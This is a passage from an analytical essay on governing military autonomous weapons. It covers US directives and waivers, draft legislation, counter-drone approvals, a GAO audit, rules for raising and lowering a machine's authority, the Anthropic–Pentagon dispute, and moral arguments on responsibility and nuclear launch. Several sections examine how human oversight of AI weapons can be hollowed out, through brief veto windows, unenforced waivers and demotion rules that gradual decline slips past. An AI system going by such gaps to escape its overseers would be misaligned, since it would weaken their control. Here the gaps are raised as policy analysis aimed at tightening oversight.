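Only the step from operator veto to unsupervised operation needs senior review, although the step from operator approval to operator veto crosses the directive's main dividing line. The base commander therefore can't remove the operator without that review. The directive makes the heads of the regional and other combatant commands responsible for ensuring that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon outside its exemption without specific approval.

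The veto exemption covers only attacks that are time-critical or massed. The swarm of twenty drones clearly qualifies, but a lone quadcopter that hovers near the fence for an hour may not. A system switched to veto mode would treat both the same. Exempt weapons still go through testing and legal review, and officials must document why the weapons are exempt.

A weapon that has passed senior review must return for another review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. This gives some protection against gradual expansion because changes are measured against the approved version rather than last year's, so ten small extensions should count together. The air base's veto mode wouldn't get this protection because it is exempt from the review. No senior official ever approved a version to compare it with,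 so the base would have to set its own baseline.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need" if one of the reviewing officials requests it. The waiver doesn't remove the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality. But the directive sets no end date for waivers, so a waiver granted for a month of attacks could remain in force after they end, like the emergency permission at the air base.

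CSIS called the senior review "incredibly rigorous", but little public evidence shows how it works in practice. According to Breaking Defense (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that the department had not yet required any weapon to go through it. Either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger a review, or the department had waived the review for those that did. Human Rights Watch reports that when civil-society groups asked again in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the review stops bad proposals, discourages people from making them, or rarely applies.

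### The overdue revision and the unfinished bill

In National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), signed on 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by about 3 September. No report of a new version had appeared by early December, so the 2023 text still seems to be in force, although the department could have revised it without announcing the change.

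The memorandum covers much more than weapons. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, it directs agencies to adopt AI faster, buy from several suppliers and review key guidance every year, and it leaves commanders and agency heads accountable for how their organisations use AI. *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by two fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, is fairly positive about the text. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, points out that it requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the directive's 2023 revision, finds more continuity with the Biden administration's policy than the White House admits, but doubts that people will trust this administration to carry out the memorandum.

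NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, worries that the Pentagon will change policy before thinking through the consequences. Republican Senator Mike Rounds expects any policy to be outdated within six months. Horowitz is less concerned about the revision because he expects the armed forces to want weapons that work reliably. His reasoning is probably right for faults that endanger their own troops or waste ammunition, but it is less reassuring about mistaken attacks far behind enemy lines, which a force may never discover.

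The department can change an executive directive by reissuing it, so some senators want part of this one in law. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would codify the review process and set criteria for testing. According to Arms Control Today, the draft would require weapons to let operators supervise them, intervene, end an engagement and take manual control. The weapons would also have to record target-selection data and the logic behind each choice. NOTUS adds that, besides keeping the repository of failures and near misses, the department would have to report incidents and share details of its safety testing with Congress.

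The records could matter most, because an investigator could use them to find out why the software chose the police helicopter, and several bases could discover that they were seeing the same fault. The supervision requirements are weaker than they sound. A veto mode with a five-second countdown has a supervisor, a cancel button and a manual mode, so it could meet every requirement even if the supervisor never has time to judge a proposal. NOTUS points out that the draft doesn't specify what human judgement would look like.

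In mid-November it was still unclear whether any of this would become law. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the House of Representatives passed its version by 216 votes to 212 in July. A Senate vote to begin debate on its bill failed that month, 50 to 46, short of the 60 votes needed, and the Senate hasn't taken up the bill since. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise, and both bills expire if Congress doesn't finish by 3 January 2027. But Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill on which the Senate's AI provisions are based, is in line to chair the committee, so the provisions could return next year even if this bill fails.

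### Faster approval for counter-drone systems

The Pentagon has made some approvals faster. Hegseth signed the first version of his counter-drone memorandum on 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov, the memorandum says officials will issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals while the longer paperwork continues if tests point to a low or manageable risk. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Lawyers should finish weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. If an official hasn't answered within 30 days, the requester must notify the secretary's front office.

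Much of this is reasonable. If forty bases buy the same interceptor, reviewing forty times whether its battery can catch fire would waste months. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reports that a joint task force, JIATF-401, will hold shared hazard assessments, technical data and approved safety measures. If one base discovers a hazard, the others could then learn of it quickly.

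Reusing a review is riskier when a system's performance depends on where it is used. The air-base classifier is much less accurate in fog. A coastal base could argue that a desert base's review is sufficient because both bases use the same system to defend a perimeter against small drones. The coastal base would then need a new review only if fog counted as a material change. A shared review should therefore list the weather, drones and surroundings included in the tests, so that the coastal base can see which of its own conditions were not tested.

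An interim approval can limit the harm from an unknown fault only if its end date is enforced. It could last 60 days, let the system act only with an operator's approval, and lapse unless the base submits its log. The memorandum requires a signed explanation for refusals. Requiring one for approvals and renewals too would show who judged the evidence good enough.

The task force is in an awkward position because it is meant to get counter-drone systems into use quickly and also coordinates their safety reviews. According to Vincent, the corrected November version sends completed legal reviews through the task force's legal adviser before they reach the department's general counsel. That may simply be efficient, but NASA's safety offices depended for funding on the activities they oversaw, and here too the reviewers would be safer reporting to a separate superior who isn't judged by the number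 of systems delivered.

The memorandum speeds up approvals without giving any system new authority. A related Pentagon programme could make it harder to separate buying a system from giving it more authority. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes an October letter in which two officials promised that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will decide which autonomous systems the department buys in quantity. Combat results are useful for choosing between two drones, but they are a poor basis for removing the operator unless someone also counts the harmless objects that passed by and what the operator stopped the system from doing.

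### What an audit of ten projects found

People also have to follow the rules. On 14 October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's watchdog, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different AI weapon or tool. The tools included software for identifying targets and for helping with tactical decisions. The Pentagon has more than 300 such projects. In a 2021 memorandum, it had set out six principles for responsible AI, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring.

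Six of the ten officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, a National Public Radio story. Four said the project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use.

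The six teams that had identified risks may be the careful ones, since every weapon carries some risk and a team that finds none may not have looked. The three that didn't know about monitoring are more worrying, because a fault can't lead anyone to withdraw authority if nobody is looking for it. Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for all 300. Even if the GAO had picked them at random, three in ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least first steps toward following the principles.

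The office that helps teach these principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled three of the posts, and the GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon accepted recommendations to fix the staffing and clarify who oversees what, but hadn't carried them out by 22 October. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, stressed that the principles come from a memorandum, not a binding instruction.

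Britain's rules cover more AI systems than the American Directive 3000.09. Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, applies to AI throughout defence, whether or not it is part of a weapon. It also has the main defence organisations appoint senior officers responsible for the ethical use of AI. A program that proposes targets to a British headquarters would therefore fall under the publication, while a similar American program can fall outside the directive and depend on principles like those the GAO examined. However, a wider rule needs more trained people to apply it.

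### Licences for machines

None of these procedures connects a system's authority to how well it performs from month to month. Licensing is one way to do that. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposed in *Adaptation of Human Licensing Examinations to the Certification of Autonomous Systems* (2019) that certifiers borrow from the way states license people. Drivers and pilots must usually show that they can see well enough, know the rules and can handle the vehicle in practice. An authority can limit their licences, for instance to daylight or one type of aircraft, or suspend them.

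An examination for the air-base system might first test how well it recognises drones, geese and helicopters in recordings that the manufacturer has never seen. Examiners would then check that it obeys its limits, such as the edge of the fixed zone and a command to stop. Finally, an opposing force would fly mock attacks on the base. A system that passed in clear weather would be licensed to act in those conditions unless the operator vetoed it, but would still need the operator's approval in fog.

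An examiner can pass a driver after half an hour because human abilities usually come together. Someone who can merge onto a busy road will almost certainly recognise a stop sign with a sticker on it, so the examiner doesn't test this. Software that can merge may not recognise the sign, so its examination has to cover far more cases, and the examiners must keep them secret so that the manufacturer can't train on them. Even 200 test cases without an error would only put an upper limit of 1.5% on the error rate, by the 3/n rule. The examination is therefore better at rejecting bad systems than at proving that one is good enough, and the remaining evidence has to come from the system's record in use.

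### Slow promotion and fast demotion

A commander who adjusts a system's authority as its record grows needs rules for both raising and lowering it. If the same score triggered both changes, small random variations would switch the system back and forth, and the crew might lose track of which mode it was in. Many designers would therefore require more evidence to raise authority than to keep it at the same level. They would also make lowering it faster, because a faulty weapon can kill someone before the evidence is complete.

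Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, tested a rule of this kind in simulation. At each interval it calculates a readiness score:

readiness = 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk

Each input runs from 0 to 1. Readiness scores of 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80 separate six levels of authority, numbered 0 to 5. To rise one level, an agent must score at least 0.05 above the next boundary three times in a row. If its readiness falls by more than 0.10 in a single interval, its authority drops immediately to the level that matches the new score. Otherwise, it keeps its current level.

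The researchers tested this fast-demotion rule on 100 simulated histories of 100 intervals each, in which conditions worsened at interval 40 and began to recover at interval 60. They compared it with a symmetric rule that required three consecutive readings to raise or lower authority. When conditions worsened suddenly, the fast-demotion rule reacted immediately and the symmetric rule reacted two intervals later. The fast-demotion rule left an agent with more authority than its score supported for an average of 0.8 of the 20 bad intervals, compared with 9.8 under the symmetric rule.

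The result reversed when the same decline was spread over 5 to 20 intervals. It then almost never included a single drop of more than 0.10, so the fast rule was almost never triggered. Agents kept too much authority for 16 to 19 of the 20 intervals under the fast rule, compared with about ten under the symmetric rule. Suppose an agent's readiness starts at 0.70, which corresponds to level 4, and falls by 0.04 a week. After ten weeks its score is 0.30, which supports only level 1, but the agent still has level 4 because the rule depends on how fast readiness falls and not on how low it is.

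The air base could make the same mistake with its indicators. In the earlier example, the share of planted errors that the operator caught fell from 96% to 92%, 86% and then 78%. A rule triggered by a fall of more than ten points in one year would never have taken effect, although the total fall was 18 points. A rule requiring a minimum of 85% would have taken effect in the third year. Shihab and colleagues suggest combining a trigger for sharp drops with one for low scores, but haven't tested the combination.

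Their simulation contained no real AI agent and attached no permissions to the levels, and the researchers chose its weights and thresholds without calibrating them. Its percentages therefore can't guide decisions about how much authority to give a weapon. The failure under gradual decline is more general because it follows from the rule itself. The rule also allows two agents in identical condition to hold different levels, if one was promoted earlier and never had a sharp enough drop, so an officer who sees that a system has level 3 can't conclude that it currently deserves that level.

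### A promotion rule for the air base

Suppose the base commander adopts a simple rule. After 3,000 consecutive recorded proposals without a machine error, in stated conditions, the system no longer needs an operator's approval to act, but an operator can still veto its proposals. It needs approval again after one confirmed wrong engagement or a material software change.

The count of machine errors has to include wrong proposals that the operator rejected, because the purpose is to learn what the machine would do without her. The current software made nine wrong proposals in 600, and at that rate it has practically no chance of making 3,000 in a row without an error.

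The 3,000 comes from applying the 3/n rule to a target of 0.1%. The table gives the chance that a system passes on its first attempt, and how soon after promotion it would make a wrong engagement, if the base sees 2,000 proposals a year and the operator cancels none of the wrong ones.

| True error rate | Chance of passing at the first attempt | Average time from promotion to a wrong engagement |
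|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Practically none | 12 days |
| 0.1% | 5% | 6 months |
| 0.05% | 22% | 1 year |
| 0.01% | 74% | 5 years |

A system that only just meets the 0.1% target will usually fail, because the test allows only a 5% risk of promoting one that misses the target, though the manufacturer may call this unfair.

Repeated attempts weaken that protection. If the count restarts after each error, a system with a 0.1% error rate at one base would need about ten years, on average, to make 3,000 correct proposals in a row by luck. If forty bases pooled their proposals, it would need about three months, and a system with twice the error rate would need two and a half years. The commander should therefore count the errors from failed attempts and judge the system on its full record, unless the manufacturer has changed the software between attempts.

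"In stated conditions" also matters because the base needs enough evidence from each condition. If 5% of the proposals come in fog, the base collects only 100 of those a year and would need thirty years to reach 3,000. It could give the system more authority in clear weather and keep operator approval in fog, or make up the shortfall with staged flights and data from foggier bases.

#### When to demote

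Demoting a system after one wrong engagement works only if someone discovers the error. If investigators found only one wrong engagement in ten, a system with a 0.1% error rate would keep its promotion for an average of five years instead of six months. People who prefer the faster mode would also have a reason to leave doubtful cases unconfirmed. It would be safer to suspend veto mode as soon as there is a credible report of a wrong engagement, and let someone outside the base decide whether the report is correct.

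The rule must also specify which causes of error lead to demotion. NOTUS reports that early in the war with Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that they had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. If only software faults led to demotion, a targeting program using the same data would keep its authority, and its next target list could contain the same kind of mistake. Any wrong engagement should therefore at least suspend the authority that led to it, whatever the cause, though the cause still matters for deciding what to fix.

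It is harder to decide how long the demotion should last. Waiting for another 3,000 proposals would take eighteen months. On the earlier assumed figures, the base misses 40 threats in every 1,000 decisions under operator approval and ten when the machine acts alone. If veto mode came close to the machine's figure, eighteen months of demotion would mean about 90 more missed threats, and would avoid roughly three wrong engagements if the system wrongly engages in 0.1% of decisions. Few commanders would accept that, and one who has to choose between eighteen months and no demotion may well decide not to demote the system at all.

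A shorter path back would make the rule easier to keep. Investigators could restore veto mode within weeks if they found a specific cause and the base excluded it, for instance by removing one class of target. But they might explain away every error like this, as NASA's engineers did when they found a special circumstance behind each unusual case of damage. To guard against this, a second wrong engagement within the next 3,000 proposals could bring back the full requirement. A system with a 0.1% error rate would have a 95% chance of making that second error, compared with 26% for a system with a 0.01% rate, so the test would distinguish between them fairly well.

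#### Which software changes count

The software condition has a similar difficulty. If the manufacturer sends an update every six weeks and every update counts as material, the system will never complete 3,000 proposals at one base without a material change. But if the manufacturer decides which updates are material, hardly any will count. A workable test is whether the update could change which objects the system proposes to attack, as retraining the classifier could. A new display wouldn't meet that test, but it might change what the operator notices, as the lack of an altitude trend on the display did aboard the Vincennes, so the crew would need to be tested again.

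Applying that test requires knowing what changed. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes guidance, in force since 8 September 2026, that requires software teams to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. A person must also approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function. Those records would help the base decide whether an update is material, but they wouldn't show how a retrained classifier behaves, because nobody can tell that from its code. Forty similar bases could learn how it behaves quickly, since together they would see 3,000 proposals in about two weeks.

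### Who judges the evidence

Under all these rules, someone has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. In 2026 the Pentagon and its supplier Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, fought over who that should be. Anthropic's contract barred the Pentagon from using Claude in lethal autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Nguyen and Horowitz recount that the Pentagon demanded use for "all lawful purposes" and Anthropic refused to drop the limits. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers, and the dispute went to court.

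Anthropic's main reason for the weapons limit was that current frontier models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in February 2026. He accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary for defence. He objected to mass surveillance because he considered it incompatible with democratic values, however well the model worked.

The government's case rests on who has the right to decide. In the White House's account of NSPM-11, authority runs from the American people through their elected president to the people who fight, and commanders answer for how they use AI. Company executives are outside that chain, but a supplier that can forbid a lawful use can affect a military operation. The White House also complains that reliance on a single supplier had left the armed forces exposed. NSPM-11 therefore requires agencies to ensure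 that nobody can disable, degrade or modify an AI system the forces depend on without prior approval, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly restrict government use.

Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon is a good sole judge of whether a model is reliable enough. Anthropic has tested its models far more than any customer has and knows how they fail, but it knows much less about the weapon, the target and the alternatives. It also has an incentive to be cautious, because an accident could damage its reputation, while the people killed in a lost battle would be someone else's. The Pentagon knows the operation and is answerable to elected officials, but it wants the capability and has proposed deep cuts to its own testing office.

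An independent laboratory could test that question. The two sides could agree in advance on the laboratory, the test conditions and a maximum error rate, and the weapons limit would lapse if the model passed. No test could settle who should decide which lawful uses are acceptable. Nguyen considers the company, the executive, the courts and Congress, and prefers Congress, particularly for domestic surveillance. Congress seems the best of the four for setting general limits, because a law binds every supplier and stays in force when contracts change. But it is too slow to decide whether each new version of a classifier may operate in specific conditions, such as fog.

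A contract that covers autonomous weapons can leave most practical questions open. NOTUS writes that Claude reportedly helped with the 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran. If people approved those targets, however little time they had to check them, Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09 might not have applied.

The ban on outside interference makes military sense because a base under attack can't risk its supplier switching off the interceptors. But it could cause trouble if the manufacturer discovers overnight that a certain paint scheme hides drones from the classifier and has to wait for permission to send a repair. The base can avoid most of this trouble by making the manufacturer responsible for the warning and the officer on duty for the decision. The contract would require the manufacturer to report a serious fault within an hour, and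 the officer would have standing authority to return the system to operator approval without changing the software or asking anyone's permission.

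## Decisions that some would keep from machines whatever the record

Any procedure for widening a machine's authority assumes that enough good evidence would justify it. Many critics of autonomous weapons share that assumption and object only that the evidence isn't good enough yet. Anthropic's chief executive took this position on using current AI models in such weapons, and a more reliable model could in principle satisfy him. Other critics want people to keep making certain decisions even if a machine would make fewer mistakes.

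Suppose the air-base software got 100,000 proposals right in a row, in every kind of weather. That record should end objections to its error rate, but not the objection that no machine should ever decide to kill a person. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues that unreliability should affect how, when and where armed forces use these weapons, but that it can't support a blanket conclusion about them. The case for a permanent ban therefore has to rest on other grounds.

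### Responsibility when no person chose the killing

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft controlled by an advanced AI bombing a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. The AI hasn't malfunctioned or misidentified them. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Prosecutors would charge a human pilot with a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom they should charge when an AI is in control.

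The programmers would be to blame if they had been negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the machine could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns from experience may do things they could not predict or control. Sparrow compares them to parents, who are not blamed for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander who sent the aircraft seems a better person to hold responsible, but Sparrow argues that punishing an officer for a machine's choices becomes less fair the more the machine really chooses its own targets. An artillery officer is responsible for a shell that lands off target because he accepted that risk when he fired, and the shell doesn't choose where to land.

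Punishing the machine itself would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if they punished it for something it hadn't done. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever be able to. If one could, its destruction in battle would matter as much as a soldier's death, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines to fight.

That leaves nobody to hold responsible, and Sparrow believes that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the killing. He argues that killing enemies without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and that their relatives have a right to know who was responsible and why. Using such weapons is therefore unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

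Sparrow thought the weapons of 2007 were still like other long-range weapons that can go astray, so he did not apply this conclusion to them. The air-base classifier is like them too. When it mistakes a helicopter for a drone, it hasn't chosen anything in the sense his argument depends on, and the commander who let it launch is responsible much as she would be for artillery. An agentic system that revises its own plan over several days comes closer to his example.

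Requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but Sparrow expected faster combat and vulnerable radio links to push armed forces toward full autonomy. He also saw that approval doesn't fully remove the problem. A fighter pilot may depend on software that displays radar data as friend-or-foe icons, and if an icon is wrong, it isn't clear how much blame the pilot deserves. The air-base operator with five seconds and one picture is in a similar position.

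### Who could answer for the machine

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) replies that the weapon Sparrow imagines is incoherent, because it is supposed to make genuine decisions without being responsible for them. If that is right, either the machine really decides and is responsible, or it doesn't and people remain responsible.

Sparrow's paper contains a possible answer in its example of child soldiers. They make decisions that their commanders don't fully control, but they don't understand the morality of killing well enough to deserve punishment. It therefore seems possible to make a decision without being responsible for it. But the example also weakens his case, because people blame the adults who send children to fight. An officer could likewise be responsible for releasing a machine that nobody could control, even if nobody is responsible for the choices it then makes.

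In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke looks to the military chain of command to decide who is responsible. At the air base, the manufacturer might be responsible for a fault it concealed, the testers for a condition they skipped, and the commander for using veto mode in fog. Armed forces already divide responsibility for accidents this way, but the recommended reprimand after Patriot shot down the F/A-18 suggests that the blame can fall on whoever was closest to the accident.

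In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes that commanders accept responsibility in advance for what a machine does. The proposal is modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients record what treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. Commanders would sign an "advance control directive" authorising what a machine may do later, when events move too fast for them to think or too slowly for them to stay attentive. Before signing, they would get to know the system through training, trials and simulation. The simulation would slow down fast systems so that commanders could reason through each decision, and speed up slow ones, such as an underwater drone on a long patrol.

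At the air base, the commander could replay a raid of twenty drones and spend ten minutes on each proposal instead of five seconds. Her directive could then list the targets, area, hours and weather she authorises, along with the mistakes she expects. Based on the logs, she would expect about 30 wrong engagements a year, mostly birds and hobby drones but occasionally a helicopter. If she signed the directive and an interceptor then hit the police helicopter, she couldn't claim she was unaware of the risk.

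The directive is less helpful with mistakes that nobody foresaw. By Devitt's own account, people are morally responsible only for consequences they could reasonably foresee. If the software killed a paraglider because of how the sun caught the canopy, the commander's signature would do little to establish moral responsibility. Someone of high rank could close this gap by accepting responsibility for everything the machine does, foreseen or not. That would be fairer than blaming an officer who never agreed to it, and it would give the victim's family someone to hold to account, but nobody would have decided that the paraglider should die.

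The medical comparison also has a weakness. A patient who signs a care directive accepts risks to her own body, while the commander accepts risks to the people in the helicopter. A directive can show who made the decision and what they knew, but not whether they had the right to impose the risk. Devitt doesn't try to settle that question, since her chapter proposes a method and leaves open what any particular directive should allow.

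### The dignity of the people killed

Sparrow's remark about vermin suggests an objection that would remain even if a commander accepted full responsibility for every death. On this view, a machine that selects and kills a person wrongs him even if it never makes a mistake, because nobody has considered him before he dies. Software has matched sensor data to a description. A soldier looking through a rifle sight might notice that the man is trying to surrender, or simply decide not to shoot.

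But much ordinary killing in war involves no such consideration. A gunner who fires at a position 20 kilometres away may never see the people he hits. Sparrow accepts part of this point. He thinks anti-personnel mines are disrespectful because nobody decides who in particular will die. Yet few people who appeal to dignity want to ban artillery. They can reply that somebody at least chose to attack that position at that time. A commander who releases an autonomous weapon over one trench for ten minutes has chosen almost as much, though, so this reply is a stronger argument against weapons that search large areas for hours.

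A human can approve an attack without considering the person targeted. The objection based on dignity therefore applies almost as strongly to the 20-second checks reported for Lavender as to a fully autonomous attack. Requiring human approval does little for the person targeted unless the rule also specifies what the human must consider.

The objection has much less force when the target is equipment. An interceptor that destroys an unmanned quadcopter doesn't violate anyone's dignity. If it hit the police helicopter by mistake, the complaint would be mostly about the error and who had accepted the risk of it, and a better classifier would make such errors less likely.

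### Knowing what a machine will do and knowing why

In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) argue that soldiers would need to place a different kind of trust in an autonomous weapon from the kind they place in equipment. In slides for a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they call the trust placed in equipment thin and the trust an autonomous weapon would need thick.

Thin trust is confidence about *what* something will do in familiar conditions, and soldiers need only this kind of trust in a rifle or a truck. Thick trust depends on knowing *why* someone acts. Soldiers need thick trust in one another because training can't include every situation they will meet. When a plan fails and the radio is dead, a sergeant can still guess what her lieutenant will do if she knows he would rather lose a bridge than shell the school beside it.

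Roff and Danks discuss weapons that can make plans and adapt to new situations. The past behaviour of such a weapon is least informative in the situations where its autonomy would be most useful. Soldiers can't rely on knowing the weapon's reasons instead, because it may have nothing like human beliefs and desires. Roff and Danks draw the odd conclusion that, at least for weapons of the near future, more autonomy means less trust.

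In Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks gives the example of a robot ordered to clear a room of hostile forces. The person who sends it in may not know whom it will classify as hostile. Danks says that people can trust a system when something surprising happens only if they understand what it prioritises.

Roff and Danks doubt that a record of reliable behaviour is enough for trust, though they don't claim that no evidence could ever be enough. They suggest other ways to build trust. A specialist handler could work with each machine, as handlers do with military animals, and the whole unit could train with it, starting with low-stakes missions. The armed forces could also change how they develop and buy these weapons, so that everyone involved understands them. The animal comparison is useful because a handler can know what frightens a dog without believing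 that it reasons like a person. But a software update could change a machine's priorities overnight, and the handler might have to start again.

Thin trust is probably enough for the air-base classifier, which does one narrow job in a fixed zone. The commander needs to know how often it is wrong in clear weather and in fog, but has little need to know about its "values". A weapon that searches for targets across a district, or an agent that changes a battle plan, is much more likely to face a choice that nobody tested. Evidence about its priorities would then matter more than its error rate on familiar cases, and testers have fewer established ways to collect that evidence.

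This is a problem for a popular proposal about how to supervise such machines. Many people want "meaningful human control" over weapons, but in *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that "control" implies micromanaging fairly simple machines, and they prefer "command". Most Western armies say they follow mission command, in which a commander sets the aim, the limits and the acceptable risk, and trusts subordinates to work out the rest.

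Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that machines meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts. Mission command relies on mutual trust and a shared understanding of the problem. Roff and Danks mean something close to this by "thick trust". If Roff and Danks are right that soldiers have no way yet to develop such trust in a machine, the word "command" describes an aim for the relationship, and using it doesn't make it safer to supervise the machine less.

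### The cost of refusing a safer machine

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, even if not perfectly. Frightened, angry or exhausted soldiers sometimes kill people they shouldn't. A machine has no life to protect, so its designers could make it wait to shoot until someone else had opened fire, and accept losing some machines as a result.

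Suppose soldiers at a force's checkpoints wrongly kill ten civilians a year and a machine would kill four. If the force kept the soldiers for the sake of dignity or clear responsibility, six more civilians would die each year. Someone who believes no record could be good enough would have to keep the soldiers even if they killed a hundred. Many critics would probably hesitate to do that, which suggests they consider dignity and responsibility very important but not absolute.

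Someone would first have to show that the machine is safer, which is difficult here too because harmless encounters are hard to count and hidden errors are hard to find. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that the laws of war require an attacker not only to recognise a target but also to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make such complex assessments. A machine's lack of emotion keeps it from panicking, but it can also lead to deaths because the machine won't refuse a cruel order out of pity.

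Armed forces could also get the benefit without replacing soldiers. Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, make a moral case for AI that doesn't commit humanitarian errors or attack its own side. A force could give software the authority to stop an attack but not to start one. The software might block a strike on a building that displays a red cross, for instance, while a person still made every decision to fire. It would sometimes block a legitimate attack and leave troops in danger, so it would also need testing. But it could prevent some of the deaths Arkin worries about without raising Sparrow's question of who chose the killing.

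### Nuclear launch and the decision to start a war

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, although their governments disagree about almost every other limit on military AI. Their statement isn't a treaty and includes no means of checking compliance. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write a prohibition into American law.

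A good record can't justify letting a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, because no useful record can form. No country has launched a nuclear weapon by mistake in the roughly 80 years since 1945. By the 3/n rule, which gives an approximate 95% upper limit on the yearly risk of an event that hasn't happened in n years, the risk could still be as high as 3.75% a year, or one mistaken launch every 27 years. Showing that the risk was below one in 10,000 a year would take 30,000 years without a mistaken launch. People have also made the launch decisions since 1945, so the record is little evidence of how safely a machine would make them alone.

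Tests can't fill the gap either, because no warning system has ever detected a real nuclear missile attack, so engineers would have to train and test the software on their own guesses about what one looks like. The procedures for withdrawing a machine's authority all work only if the force survives the first error and can respond to it.

A false alarm in 1983 shows what a person can add. A Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false, partly because he doubted that a real attack would start with so few. He had no earlier case to go by, so he asked himself what the Americans could have been trying to achieve. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had set off the alarm. This was a single incident, and another officer might have reacted differently.

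The main military argument for automating retaliation is deterrence. An automatic response would remove an enemy's hope of escaping punishment by killing a country's leaders in a surprise attack. But leaders can also guard against this by arranging for other people to decide on retaliation if they are killed.

Even a firm rule about launch would still allow some dangerous uses of AI, such as interpreting the warning data and recommending a response. A president who had a few minutes to decide and saw only the software's assessment would be in much the same position as the operator at the air base. The president would have more control over the launch with an additional source of warning that didn't depend on that software.

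Starting a war may be another decision to keep from machines. Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, considers a state that deploys unsupervised autonomous weapons in peacetime to watch for threats and respond to them. Under traditional just war theory, only a legitimate political authority may start a war. If the weapons attacked first, hostilities could begin without a decision by any such authority.

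Phillips doesn't oppose autonomous weapons in general, and he rejects Roff's 2015 argument that using them would do disproportionate harm by angering opponents and setting off an arms race. He replies that any large military advantage causes resentment, and that states must still try peaceful means first. But he finds it unclear whether weapons that begin hostilities on their own can satisfy the requirement of proper authority. A low error rate wouldn't help, since a machine could correctly identify a foreign warplane and still lack the authority to start a war over it. The air base largely avoids this risk by letting its interceptors act unsupervised only against small drones over its own fuel depot. Using the same system on a disputed border would be much harder to justify.

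### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, but governments disagree about whether to add specific prohibitions and limits, and whether to make them legally binding.

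The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty that, according to Anews, would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrict the rest. Better evidence could in principle show that a weapon is predictable enough to be allowed, but no evidence would exempt one that targets people. Under such a treaty, the air base might be able to use its interceptors against drones, subject to restrictions, but could never let the same software attack intruders on foot. Devitt notes that in 2021 the ICRC also called for effective human supervision and the ability to deactivate a weapon in time, which would count against the unsupervised mode over the fuel depot.

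Many governments want a treaty too. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on one. In October 2026, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument. Halfway through the Geneva conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

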